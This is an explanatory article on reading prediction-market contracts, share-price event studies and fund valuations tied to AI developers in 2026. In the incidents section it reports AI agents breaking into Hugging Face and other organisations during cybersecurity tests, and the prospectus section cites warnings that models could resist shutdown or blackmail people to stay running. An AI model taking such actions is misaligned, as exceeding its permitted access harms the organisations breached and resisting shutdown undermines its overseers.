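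Other headlines describe their contracts just as loosely. On 27 April, Polymarket traders gave a 96.9% chance that an "AI data center moratorium" would pass before 2027, according to Struct's *Artificial Intelligence Markets*. Under the rules in Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?*, the contract pays if a law suspends approvals anywhere in the United States, so one state's law could be enough. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* listed a Kalshi contract at 32% in March that would pay even if Congress only restricted Americans' use of language models from abroad.

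The outcome of a contract can also depend on how its rules calculate a number. One Polymarket contract let traders bet on Anthropic's valuation at its listing, in brackets of $250 billion. *Anthropic Aktie* uses a count of shares outstanding that values the company at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83. Headlines that put the valuation above $2 trillion at $111.50 a share must have been based on a larger count, perhaps one that included shares promised to employees. That count gives almost $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so a trader could predict the share price exactly and still pick the wrong bracket.

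On Kalshi, a staff member decides how the rules apply, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. On Polymarket, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA deposit coins and vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so each voter tries to guess how the others will vote. The truth is usually the easiest answer to agree on, and a reputation for honesty raises the coin's value. The system can still fail. In a contract on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, holders of "yes" waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office, then pushed for a vote in their favour, although the apparent agreement had collapsed.

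A dispute of this kind arose in June 2026 over a Polymarket contract on Anthropic. The contract, opened in March, asked traders to bet on when Anthropic would release Claude Mythos, a model known from a leak, or another model with all the features that the leak described. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a member of the Mythos family, to the public and released Mythos 5 to a much smaller group. Shortly afterwards the market's operators clarified that any model counts if its official name includes "Mythos" or Anthropic officially describes it as "Mythos-class". Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull’arrivo di Claude Mythos* reports that traders who had bet on other dates were angry and argued that Fable was far more limited than the leaked model. Trading had reached nearly $3 million, and a day later it was still unclear who would get paid. Until then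 the price had combined the probability that Anthropic would release something with the probability that the people applying the rules would call it Mythos.

### Check the volume and the spread

The percentage that Polymarket displays is a midpoint, which can hide a wide spread. Buying "no" at 65 cents amounts to selling "yes" at 35. Polymarket's *Anthropic IPO by __?* showed the following quotes in early November:

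| Listing by | Displayed | Buy "yes" | Buy "no" | Implied range | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November | 49% | 62¢ | 65¢ | 35–62% | $13,030 |
| 31 December | 68% | 69.2¢ | 33.6¢ | 66–69% | $1,587,784 |

Neither someone who put the chance of a listing by 23 November at 40% nor someone who put it at 60% had a reason to trade. The spread was wider on an earlier contract on the same listing, Orrery's *Will Anthropic IPO by October 31, 2026?*, which displayed 43 cents with a spread of 73 cents and $298 of liquidity. If 43 cents was the midpoint, buyers were offering about 6 cents and sellers were asking about 80.

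Wide spreads also let inconsistent prices persist. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, buying one "yes" share in each of the seven valuation brackets cost $1.115 in total, although at most one share could pay $1.

A large total volume can mislead because it includes all trading since the contract opened. Trading over the last day or week better indicates how many people support today's price. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that the vast majority of markets on the American midterm elections were extremely thin, and warned that small bets could move their odds. Contracts on AI laws or an AGI announcement, with a few thousand dollars of recent trading, are at least as vulnerable.

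### Correct for fees and locked capital

A trader who buys "no" for 96 cents hopes to earn 4 cents, but could earn interest by putting the 96 cents into Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Let a be the price of "yes", n the price of "no", f the fee per contract, and R the amount to which one dollar in Treasury bills grows by the time of resolution. If the exchange pays no interest, a trader who cares only about the average return and puts the probability at q

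- buys "yes" only if q is above (a + f) × R;
- buys "no" only if 1 − q is above (n + f) × R.

A trader leaves the price alone if neither "yes" nor "no" has a higher expected return than Treasury bills. A price is therefore compatible with any probability between 1 − (n + f) × R and (a + f) × R, where a and n are the prices of "yes" and "no" in dollars, f is the fee, and R is what a dollar in bills grows to by resolution. Suppose "yes" costs 30 cents and "no" costs 71, the fee is 1 cent, and resolution is a year away with bills paying 4%. Then R is 1.04, and the range runs from 25% to 32%.

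The correction matters most for unlikely events. Suppose the true risk of a disaster within a year is 0.1%, and ignore fees. A trader who knows this will pay at most 0.999 / 1.04 = 96.1 cents for "no", which means selling "yes" for at least 3.9 cents. If "yes" trades at 3 cents, the price implies thirty times the true risk, but the trader would still earn more from Treasury bills. Over five years, with a true risk of 0.5%, R is 1.217 and the trader will not sell "yes" below about 18 cents.

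Informed traders won't sell below this price floor, but someone still has to pay the inflated price. A well-informed buyer of the one-year contract would pay less than 0.1 cents. Those who pay 3 or 4 cents might enjoy long odds or want insurance. Between 0.1 and 3.9 cents, no informed trader wants to buy or sell, so the quoted price can fall anywhere in that range, and an onlooker can learn little from it.

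Interest on the locked-up money lowers the floor. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a similar reward in 2025, but only for selected long-dated contracts. If an exchange pays 3% while Treasury bills pay 4%, the one-year floor drops from 3.9 cents to 1.1, and the five-year floor from 18 cents to between 5 and 6. If it pays the full 4%, the floor reflects only the true risk and the fees. Exchanges can change their rates, so a reader needs to check what the particular contract pays. A trader may also demand extra compensation for the risk that the exchange fails within five years.

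Actual prices sometimes fall below the floor. In late April, Polymarket's contracts on Baidu and Meituan having the best model two months later traded at 0.1 and 0.2 cents, although the calculation gives about 0.7 cents even for an impossible event. One possible reason is that only one developer can win. A trader who holds "no" on ten developers is sure to collect at least nine dollars, so an exchange can release most of that money early. This would not apply to a contract on a single disaster, which isn't part of a set in which only one outcome can happen.

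### Ask who may trade, and how much

In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) studied whether the make-up of the traders distorts the price. For the 2024 American presidential election, they compared PredictIt, which let each trader invest at most $850 per contract, with four markets that had no tight limits on bets. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The four markets without tight limits scored between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt scored 0.219, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

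A cap on how much each trader can bet leaves little reward for correcting a wrong price. If "yes" costs 53 cents and a trader has good evidence that it is worth 60, a capped stake of $850 buys about 1,600 contracts, for an expected profit of $112. Few people would do weeks of research for that. On Kalshi, which had no such cap, traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to the politics of the places where they lived. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats, so people there seem to have bet more on the candidate they liked.

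The scores for the national race are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because the race had only one outcome. A constant forecast of 53% for Trump would have scored about 0.22, and one of 59% about 0.17. The capped and uncapped markets therefore differed by about five percentage points, and a Harris win would have reversed their ranking. PredictIt was also smaller and had politically engaged users, so the cap may not explain the whole gap. Crane and Strumpf's result for small contracts is more relevant to AI. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House districts attracted under $250,000 altogether and scored 0.241, worse than the FiveThirtyEight polling model's 0.192. Most safety-related contracts on AI developers are closer to that size than to the size of a presidential market.

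Results from 2026 are also less favorable to prediction markets. The Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, studied 645 primary elections and found that underdogs in competitive races won roughly 30% more often than Kalshi's prices implied. HR NEWS warns that the group has a point of view, but the finding is at least a reason not to treat a price of 95 cents as near certainty.

#### Insiders at AI developers

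People who work for a developer know things that outsiders cannot, and some seem to have bet on them. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions tied to events at OpenAI, in 60 wallets (pseudonymous accounts on Polymarket). In one case, 13 new wallets bet over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI presented its browser. Suspicious timing does not prove that an employee placed the bets, since an outsider who spotted a leak could have bet at the same time.

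In the best-documented case, prosecutors charged a Google engineer with using internal data to bet on which searches would top Google's annual list. He allegedly staked $2.75 million on 25 outcomes and made $1.2 million (Hively, 2026, *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets*). The CFTC has also filed a civil complaint.

Exchanges forbid much insider trading. Kalshi bars anyone with material non-public information from trading its pause contract. In March 2026 Polymarket banned trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trading by people with authority or influence over the outcome (CBS News' *Polymarket buckles down on insider trading after scrutiny over suspiciously timed bets*). A director at Better Markets, which campaigns for financial reform, doubts that platforms can police themselves.

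Astral Codex Ten defends insider trading from the point of view of someone who uses the market's prices as forecasts, arguing that it hurts other traders but can only make prices more accurate. If an engineer knows that a model failed its safety tests and buys "yes" on a pause, the price rises and everyone who sees it gets a better estimate of the chance of a pause. An effective ban would exclude people like this engineer, whose knowledge the price should reflect.

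Insiders need someone to trade against. Imagine a dealer who quotes prices on a contract that outsiders put at 30%. Ordinary customers buy or sell at random, and insiders know the answer. If one order in ten comes from an insider, the dealer breaks even by buying "yes" at 26 cents and selling it at 34. If half do, the dealer has to buy at about 12 cents and sell at 56, because 56% of buy orders would then come when the answer is yes. At such prices ordinary customers leave, which raises the insiders' share of orders and widens the spread again. Eventually nobody may be left to take the other side, in which case the price won't reflect what the insiders know.

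Timing also weakens the case for letting insiders trade. If their trades move the price only a few hours before an announcement, the added accuracy is little use to anyone planning for a dangerous model. An executive who can order a training pause could also buy "yes" before ordering it. Letting ordinary employees trade but excluding the decision-makers would avoid this last problem, but the dealer would still face better-informed traders. For a small contract on safety, losing counterparties seems to me the more serious danger, since there are so few to begin with.

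### One contract from start to finish

ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* reproduces the rules of a Polymarket contract that traded at about 6 cents in April 2026 and at 21.2 cents on 3 June. It pays if at least three of these six events happen:

1. Nvidia's shares close 50% below their all-time high.
2. A listed fund of semiconductor shares closes 40% below its all-time high.
3. OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
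4. Another company acquires OpenAI.
5. The rental price of the H100, an Nvidia chip, stays at or below $1 for five days.
6. TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro shares close 50% below their all-time high.

Three of the six events are falls in chip and hardware shares, which tend to happen together, so a stock market slump could be enough to meet the rules even if every developer thrived. Someone could acquire OpenAI during a boom, and the H100 could become cheap because better chips replaced it. A reader should also check whether one of the five companies in the last condition already trades at half its peak, because then only two more events are needed. The rules require the events to occur "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe", which could mean a 90-day window or a period around the deadline. ClearMarket gives the rules a C for clarity because they name several sources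 but no way to choose between them.

The contract's total volume had reached $2.27 million by 3 June, but only $1,500 of that was traded in the previous 24 hours, which is a reason for caution about its price. It is also better to take the price from the exchange itself than from ClearMarket, whose display is inconsistent. ClearMarket shows 100% for an earlier version of the contract that ended in December 2025 and 0.1% for one that ended in March 2026, although a downturn by December would also have been a downturn by March.

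ClearMarket gives no spread, so assume that "yes" cost 22.2 cents and "no" 79.8, with no fee and no interest on positions. With 211 days to go and Treasury bills at 4%, R is 1.023. The formula gives a range from 18% to 23%.

Buyers who own technology shares may want the contract as insurance, so they may pay more than the probability warrants. If a dollar is worth one and a half times as much to them in a downturn, the lower end of the range falls to about 13%. The June price therefore suggests a probability between 13% and 23%. This range is uncertain too, because of doubts about the 90-day rule and because so little money supported the price.

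The same calculation for April, again with a 2-cent spread, gives a range of 2% to 7% before any allowance for insurance. The rise is too large for interest and spread to explain, but so little money is traded that a few determined buyers might have caused part of it. Even without them, the rise wouldn't be evidence of greater concern about safety, because a severe accident that bankrupted one developer but left demand for chips intact would meet only one of the six conditions, and "yes" would pay nothing.

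## Measuring how safety news moves a developer's value

The level of a price mixes everything that could help or hurt a developer. A sudden change straight after a piece of news is easier to interpret, because fewer causes fit into a few hours than into the six weeks over which the bubble contract rose. Economists measure such changes with an event study, which has four steps:

1. Find the moment when the news became public. If traders knew part of it earlier, the price has already moved, so the study captures only the surprise.
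2. Estimate the return that the share would have had without the news. The usual guide is beta, the amount by which the share has typically moved when the market moved 1%. With a beta of 1.5, a 2% rise in the market should lift the share by about 3%.
3. Subtract this expected return from the actual one. The remainder is the abnormal return.
4. Ask what else happened in the same window.

Anthropic's shares on 23 November 2026 show why the second step matters. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) describes an afternoon when the Nasdaq 100 index was up 5.8% on the return of Jensen Huang, who had abruptly left the chipmaker Nvidia, while Anthropic's shares slid. Closing prices imply that they lost only about 1.4% that day, but the abnormal return was about −7% at a beta of 1 and about −10% at a beta of 1.5. The possible reasons Moadel gives, Anthropic's governance and the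 supply of new shares, are not safety news.

### From a price fall to a loss

Let V be the developer's value if a bad event is certain not to happen, p the probability of the event, and L the share of value lost if it does happen. For investors who care only about the average outcome, the price is V × (1 − pL). When news changes p, it follows that

price fall = change in probability × share of value lost if the event happens,

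with the fall measured as a fraction of V. If the chance that a government withdraws a model rises from 10% to 30%, and the model accounts for a quarter of the developer's value, the price should fall by 20% × 25% = 5%.

The price fall alone cannot distinguish a likely small loss from an unlikely large one. An event contract on the same event can supply the missing probability if both prices come from the same moment.

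### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without restriction, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of Anthropic's computing, are military contractors, so under Hegseth's interpretation Anthropic could not have remained a leading developer. Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of its models in military contracts.

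Astral Codex Ten collected the market prices. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those prices, using traders' estimate of a 28% chance that the designation would survive in court.

| | Before | Lowest point | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetual on Anthropic's value | $550 billion | $475 billion | $550 billion |
| Contract on a valuation above $500 billion in 2026 | 90% | 76% | 83% |
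| Loss of value if the designation stood | – | 49% | None |
| Chance of a $500 billion valuation if it stood | – | 40% | 65% |

The perpetual fell by 75 / 550, or 13.6%. If the probability of designation had risen from zero to 28%, the implied loss from a designation was 13.6% / 28%, or about half the company's value. After the price recovered, the same calculation gives a loss of zero.

The event contract did not recover fully. Suppose the chance of a $500 billion valuation would return to 90% if a court struck the designation down. With a 72% chance of that ruling, the contract's price of 83% implies a 65% chance of the valuation if the designation stood. Traders in this contract still seem to have expected some damage. Even modest damage could matter to them, because the perpetual stood only 10% above the contract's threshold.

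The 28% is the weakest input. Astral Codex Ten gave it alongside the recovered price, and traders may have thought a designation more likely when the price was at its lowest. If they put the chance at 60% then, the implied loss shrinks to 23% of the company's value. If instead they already put the chance at 10% before the announcement, the implied loss grows to 70%.

The recovery also includes the effect of good news. Claude rose from 120th place in Apple's App Store in January to first, apparently because people admired Anthropic's stand. Astral Codex Ten estimated that, on Anthropic's reading of the law, the designation threatened roughly a tenth of the company's business. A 28% chance of losing a tenth is an expected loss of 2.8%, or $15 billion, which a modest gain in customers would offset. A federal court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to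 AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling fits the traders' view, although one correct forecast is little evidence of skill.

All of this concerns political risk. The dispute was about what a customer could do with the models, and no model had caused harm, so the episode does not show how investors would react to an accident.

### The incidents of July to October

The summer's events were much more closely related to safety risk. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models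 breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). OpenAI announced its two-week training pause on 18 August and a wider pause by 25 September. Three days later, news came that it had shelved the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests, which Reuters relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Neither company's shares were listed at the time, which leaves three substitutes. None of them gives a clean measurement.

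Perpetual futures are the most promising source of prices for this measurement, because they trade at night and at weekends and their prices can react within minutes. A study would measure the price change from just before to just after each disclosure, then subtract the change in a stock index future over the same period. For the Hugging Face attack, that period would have to start when traders learned of OpenAI's role, since a window around 16 July would test only whether they had guessed it. The market for OpenAI contracts is also so small that the effect of one large order could look like a reaction to news. If an exchange blends the contract's own past price into its reference price, as Ventuals did, the reference price is also slow to adjust.

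Private valuations change too rarely to isolate the effect of safety news. Investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion in May, according to TheWrap, and at about $1.5 trillion in November. The disclosure of the breaches came between those valuations, but so did a 47% rise in quarterly revenue. OpenAI cut its asking price in private fundraising by about 11% in the autumn after the pauses, but the Nasdaq also fell by more than 11% between early October and 19 November, according to WGCU. If OpenAI's value moves one-for-one with the index (a beta of 1), a general fall in technology shares could explain the whole cut. OpenAI may also have asked for too much at first, since an asking price is not a sale price.

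Publicly traded companies that own part of a developer have a share price every day, but most own too little for that price to show clearly how safety news affects the developer. Astral Codex Ten estimated that, early in the year, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each held about a tenth of Anthropic. If a company worth $2 trillion owns a tenth of a developer worth $1 trillion, a 10% fall in the developer's value should lower the company's share price by 0.5%, and large companies' share prices routinely move that much in a day.

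SoftBank is more exposed to OpenAI, but its shares illustrate a different problem, which is that other news can move the price at the same time. In the week of 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and that Friday SoftBank fell 14.5%, its worst day in more than two years. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, describes a worldwide sell-off that day. The MSCI Asia Pacific index lost 3.3% and the chipmaker TSMC about 6%, while investors worried about Nvidia, a new Congress that might block data centres, and Apple's plans for its own AI agent. SoftBank's abnormal loss was 11% at a beta of 1 and less than 5% at a beta of 3, and any of these worries could explain it instead of the lawsuit.

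A small price reaction to the summer incidents would not have been surprising. Suppose a government crackdown would halve a developer's value, and a breach raises the chance of a crackdown by two percentage points. The price should then fall by only 1%.

### Did OpenAI postpone its listing over safety?

WGCU reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's plans to list, probably until 2027, after the Hugging Face incident. TheWrap says the company has filed to go public and is considering a listing next year. At a conference in November, Altman said only, "We will go public at some point."

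The reason is less certain. Altman's September remark about safety decisions is good evidence that safety was at least the public explanation. But the June report of a likely delay over the valuation came before the attack, so safety cannot have been the original reason. The attack may still have settled the decision.

Even a perfect record of prices in September would not resolve this. SoftBank's fall in June suggests that traders already expected a delay and so were less surprised when it was confirmed.

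### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft registration to the American securities regulator in June and published its prospectus on 26 October. On 18 November it sold shares at $83, above its intended range of $70 to $78. Existing holders sold about 24 million of the 980 million shares in the offering (Anthropic, 2026), and WGCU identifies those holders as the company's seven founders.

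The offering raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June. Companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. The banks then used their option to sell 147 million extra shares, which took the total to $119.5 billion.

At the offer price, Anthropic is worth $1.1 trillion on the smaller share count and $1.5 trillion on the larger, which includes stock options and restricted stock, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). An event study gives the same percentage change on either count, but converting it into dollars requires choosing one. A 10% fall from the offer price is $110 billion on the smaller count and $150 billion on the larger.

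The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $115.10 on the first day. The table combines closing prices from AskTraders' *Anthropic Shares Trade 32% Above $83 IPO Price*, AskTraders' *Anthropic Stock Down Premarket After Closing Below $83 IPO Price* and MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. The closes for 20 and 23 November are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

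| Date | Close | Change | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% from offer | First day of trading |
| 20 November | About $88.90 | −8.5% | Worldwide sell-off |
| 23 November | About $87.60 | −1.4% | Technology shares surge |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | First close below the offer price |
| 25 November | $82.79 | +1.1% | Low of $73.85 during the day |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | Addition to MSCI indexes approaches |
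| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Training delay |
| 2 December | $111.78 | +5.0% in two days | New analyst ratings |
| 3 December | $121.04 | +8.3% | Nasdaq 100 place announced |

At $121.04 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion on the smaller share count and $2.2 trillion on the larger. Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) describes investors as still working out how to value the first company of its kind on a stock exchange. Researchers running an event study therefore have no long price history from which to estimate its beta, and no close listed competitor whose beta they could use instead.

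### What the prospectus says about catastrophe

Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It said models could resist being shut down, blackmail people to stay in operation, or gain access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic also uses its models to help develop new ones, which could inherit flaws that are hard to detect. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the prospectus cites the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do.

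The warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing take up 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX's took up 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's and 50,400 in the one from Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. But length is a poor measure of danger, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, and many of the pages cover ordinary business problems. The listed risks also include the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

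The prospectus warned of extinction and came out more than three weeks before the first trade, so the warning was already public when the shares traded at $83. An investor could accept the warning and still pay that price, because shareholders lose no more on their shares in an extinction than in a bankruptcy. The warning therefore does not show what probability investors assigned to extinction, and repeating it in a later filing should not move the share price.

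Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI could trigger broad reputational damage" to the industry. This complicates the choice of benchmark. If an accident at OpenAI lowers all AI shares by 6%, a study that subtracts the average return of AI shares will find no effect on Anthropic. Subtracting the return of a broad index preserves most of the effect but also leaves in the effects of all other AI news that day, so a researcher should try both benchmarks.

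### A training delay and a 16% rise

Anthropic's postponement of pre-training on 30 November was the first major safety decision by a developer with listed shares. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The shares rose 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

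The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the shares had other reasons to go up. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that they were already up more than 3% before the market opened, after an 11% rise in the previous session. Funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy Anthropic's shares because it was joining those indexes the next day. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* also cites an analyst's estimate that annualised revenue could approach $89.1 billion by December, up from $81 billion at the end of October. It lists the delay as bad news for the shares.

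The delay was public by 11:21 a.m. New York time, when EconoTimes published *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Someone with minute-by-minute prices and the exact time of Amodei's announcement could measure the jump around it. The daily figure mixes that jump with hours of buying for other reasons.

Theory does not predict the direction either. The developer in the earlier valuation formula has 6% growth, a 10% required return and a 1% yearly hazard of total loss. Losing six weeks of growth would lower its value by about 0.7%, while cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.9% would raise it by 2%. A delay could easily be worth its cost to shareholders, but only if it makes a disaster less likely. Traders might also have judged that the delay hardly mattered; an analyst at Wedbush Securities expected no big disruption.

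Either effect would be tiny compared with the usual movements of these shares. Over the five trading days before the announcement, the standard deviation of the daily change was 7.7%. A single abnormal return would have to be about twice that, or 15%, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Researchers usually reduce noise by averaging many events, since the error shrinks with the square root of their number. To detect an average effect of 1%, they would need (2 × 7.7 / 1)², or about 240 independent events. If the daily standard deviation falls to 3%, 36 events would be enough. Five days are too few to estimate the volatility reliably, but for now I would treat any claim about how the market reacted to one safety announcement by Anthropic as a guess.

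### Borrowing the shares to bet against them

How well a price reacts to bad news also depends on whether pessimists can sell. Owners who are free to sell can do so when they learn of a safety problem, but someone who owns no shares has to borrow them first. The fund manager Dan Niles tried to borrow shares on the first day, when the price was up about 30%, and again the next morning, but found none available either time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's 20X Sales Valuation Makes Samsung And Hynix Look Like Bargains*. He objected to the valuation of 20 times yearly revenue, but someone with evidence of a dangerous model would also have been unable to borrow shares.

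Borrowing shares seems to have become easier within days. The Investing.com headline *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* indicates that traders had borrowed and sold a growing number of shares. More shares should become available as early owners gain the right to sell. According to EconoTimes, up to 303 million restricted securities, equal to about a quarter of the shares sold in the public offering, could become eligible for sale on 15 December.

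Several firms also planned funds that gain when Anthropic's shares fall, due to begin trading on 23 November. Asianet Newsable's *A New Wave Of Anthropic ETFs Is Coming* lists one that aims for the opposite of the share's daily return and several that aim for twice the opposite. Buyers don't need to borrow shares and cannot lose more than they invest. But the daily target makes the funds unsuitable for holding over a long period. If the share rises 10% one day and returns to its starting price the next, a fund that aims for twice the opposite loses 20% and then gains 18.2%, for a net loss of 5.5%. A trader who expects an accident at some unknown time in the next two years could lose most of the stake to such swings before the accident happens.

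Buying by index funds will be another source of price movements in December. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on the 21st, and JPMorgan expects funds that track the index to buy about $12.7 billion of its shares, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). That is about 105 million shares at the 3 December price, less than half of an average day's trading. The direction of the effect is uncertain, since SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the same index in July. If safety news about Anthropic breaks that week, researchers running an event study will also have to separate the effect of the news from the effect of this trading.

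## Reading the price of a fund that holds AI developers

Before Anthropic's listing, small investors who wanted a stake in the company could buy shares in a closed-end fund that already had one. The price of such a share is the value of the fund's holdings plus a premium or minus a discount. Buyers pay a premium for easy access to private companies, and they demand a discount for fees and the trouble of getting out. Safety risk affects the price mainly through the value of the holdings, which falls if a safety incident hurts a developer, so a reader needs to separate that value from the premium or discount. Comparing the share price with the fund's net asset value (NAV) does this only if the NAV is up to date.

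### How a fund values a private stake

The Fundrise Innovation Fund, which trades on the New York Stock Exchange as VCX, shows how old a NAV can get. Financial Samurai (2026), a personal-finance blog, reviewed the fund's filings with the SEC, the American securities regulator. Its author owns VCX shares and Fundrise sponsors his site, so his reading of the filings deserves more trust than his price forecasts.

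The fund's valuation committee chooses a value, called a mark, for each private stake. It usually takes the mark from the latest funding round and keeps it until another round or a similar event. Anthropic closed a round at a $965 billion valuation on 28 May 2026. By the end of July its annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, up from $47 billion ten weeks earlier, but the mark stayed the same because there was no new round.

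The committee also has some discretion over valuations. In the second quarter it left its valuations of OpenAI and the software company Databricks unchanged. It cut its valuation of the weapons maker Anduril by 28.6%, although investors had valued Anduril at $61 billion in May and buyers of existing shares were paying prices that implied a higher value. The fund's stake in Anthropic produced $97 million of its $101 million gain for the quarter.

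VCX calculates its NAV at the end of each quarter and publishes it about two months later, so on 20 November the latest published NAV was for 30 June. The fund's returns were 0% in April, 0% in May and 14.39% in June. Anyone studying how NAV responds to news would find no reaction to the events of April and May, then a jump in June.

An old NAV can make a premium look larger than it is. VCX listed in March at $31.25 with a NAV of $18.97, a premium of 65%. If the fund had already used the Anthropic mark it adopted in June, the NAV would have been about $23 and the premium 36%.

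Outsiders cannot easily check the fund's valuations, because it holds many stakes through vehicles whose names don't identify the company. Financial Samurai worked out that three vehicles, together worth about $112 million, held Anthropic shares in March, and that one of them, worth $36 million, was gone by June. Based on the March holdings listed by the data site Equibles, the missing vehicle appears to be HOF Capital AG Follow On. SaxeCap Advisors VIII ($56.4 million) could be the second. The third could be HOF Capital AP Growth ($19.5 million) or AI Access 12 ($20 million), since either brings the total to about $112 million.

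The fund disposed of the missing stake at about $258 per Anthropic share, and later marked its remaining shares at $589 for the end of that quarter. Keeping the stake would have raised the June NAV from $21.70 to $22.99. The filing gives no reason for the disposal, and investors could not learn of it until 28 August.

### Why nobody can exchange the shares for the assets

The price of an exchange-traded fund (ETF) stays near its net asset value (NAV) because large dealers can exchange the underlying assets for new shares, or shares for the assets. If a share trades at $105 and the assets behind it cost $100, a dealer can buy the assets, deliver them to the fund for a new share and sell that share for a $5 profit before costs. If the share trades at $95, the dealer can buy it and exchange it for the $100 of assets. Dealers repeat these trades until the gap is about equal to their costs.

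VCX has no such mechanism. Before the listing, the fund sold new shares to investors and ran a programme to buy shares back. Financial Samurai reports that the sales ended in February and the buybacks in March.

An outsider who thought VCX too expensive would have had to short it and buy the same private holdings as a hedge. Small investors could not buy those holdings, which was why they wanted VCX. VCX shares were also scarce, with about 90% of the fund's value under a six-month lock-up, according to Zonebourse's *Un début de cotation fou pour Fundrise Innovation*.

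### VCX from March to November 2026

Press reports from the first week differ on the fund's NAV. Bloomberg's *Fund With Anthropic Stake Extends Drop in Stunning IPO Reversal* gives $18.97, while Ji's *The hot Fundrise VCX fund falls 45% as IPO mania subsides* gives $18.26. The filings support the higher figure. If the NAV was $21.70 at the end of June after a quarterly return of 14.39%, it was 21.70 / 1.1439 = $18.97 at the end of March. Dividing net assets of $678.9 million on that date by $18.97 gives 35.8 million shares. The lower figure may be an older NAV, but the 4% difference hardly matters because the share price is ten times either figure.

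| Date in 2026 | Share price | Latest NAV | Premium or discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March, listing price | $31.25 | $18.97 | +65% |
| 19 March, close | About $76 | $18.97 | +301% |
| 25 March, peak | $575 | $18.97 | +2,931% |
| 26 March, close | $262 | $18.97 | +1,281% |
| 27 March, close | $173 | $18.97 | +812% |
| 17 April, close | $84.47 | $18.97 | +345% |
| 12 August, close | $31.89 | $18.97 | +68% |
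| 17 August, close | $41.00 | $18.97 | +116% |
| 9 September | About $35 | $21.70 | +61% |
| 20 November | $14.30 | $21.70 | −34% |

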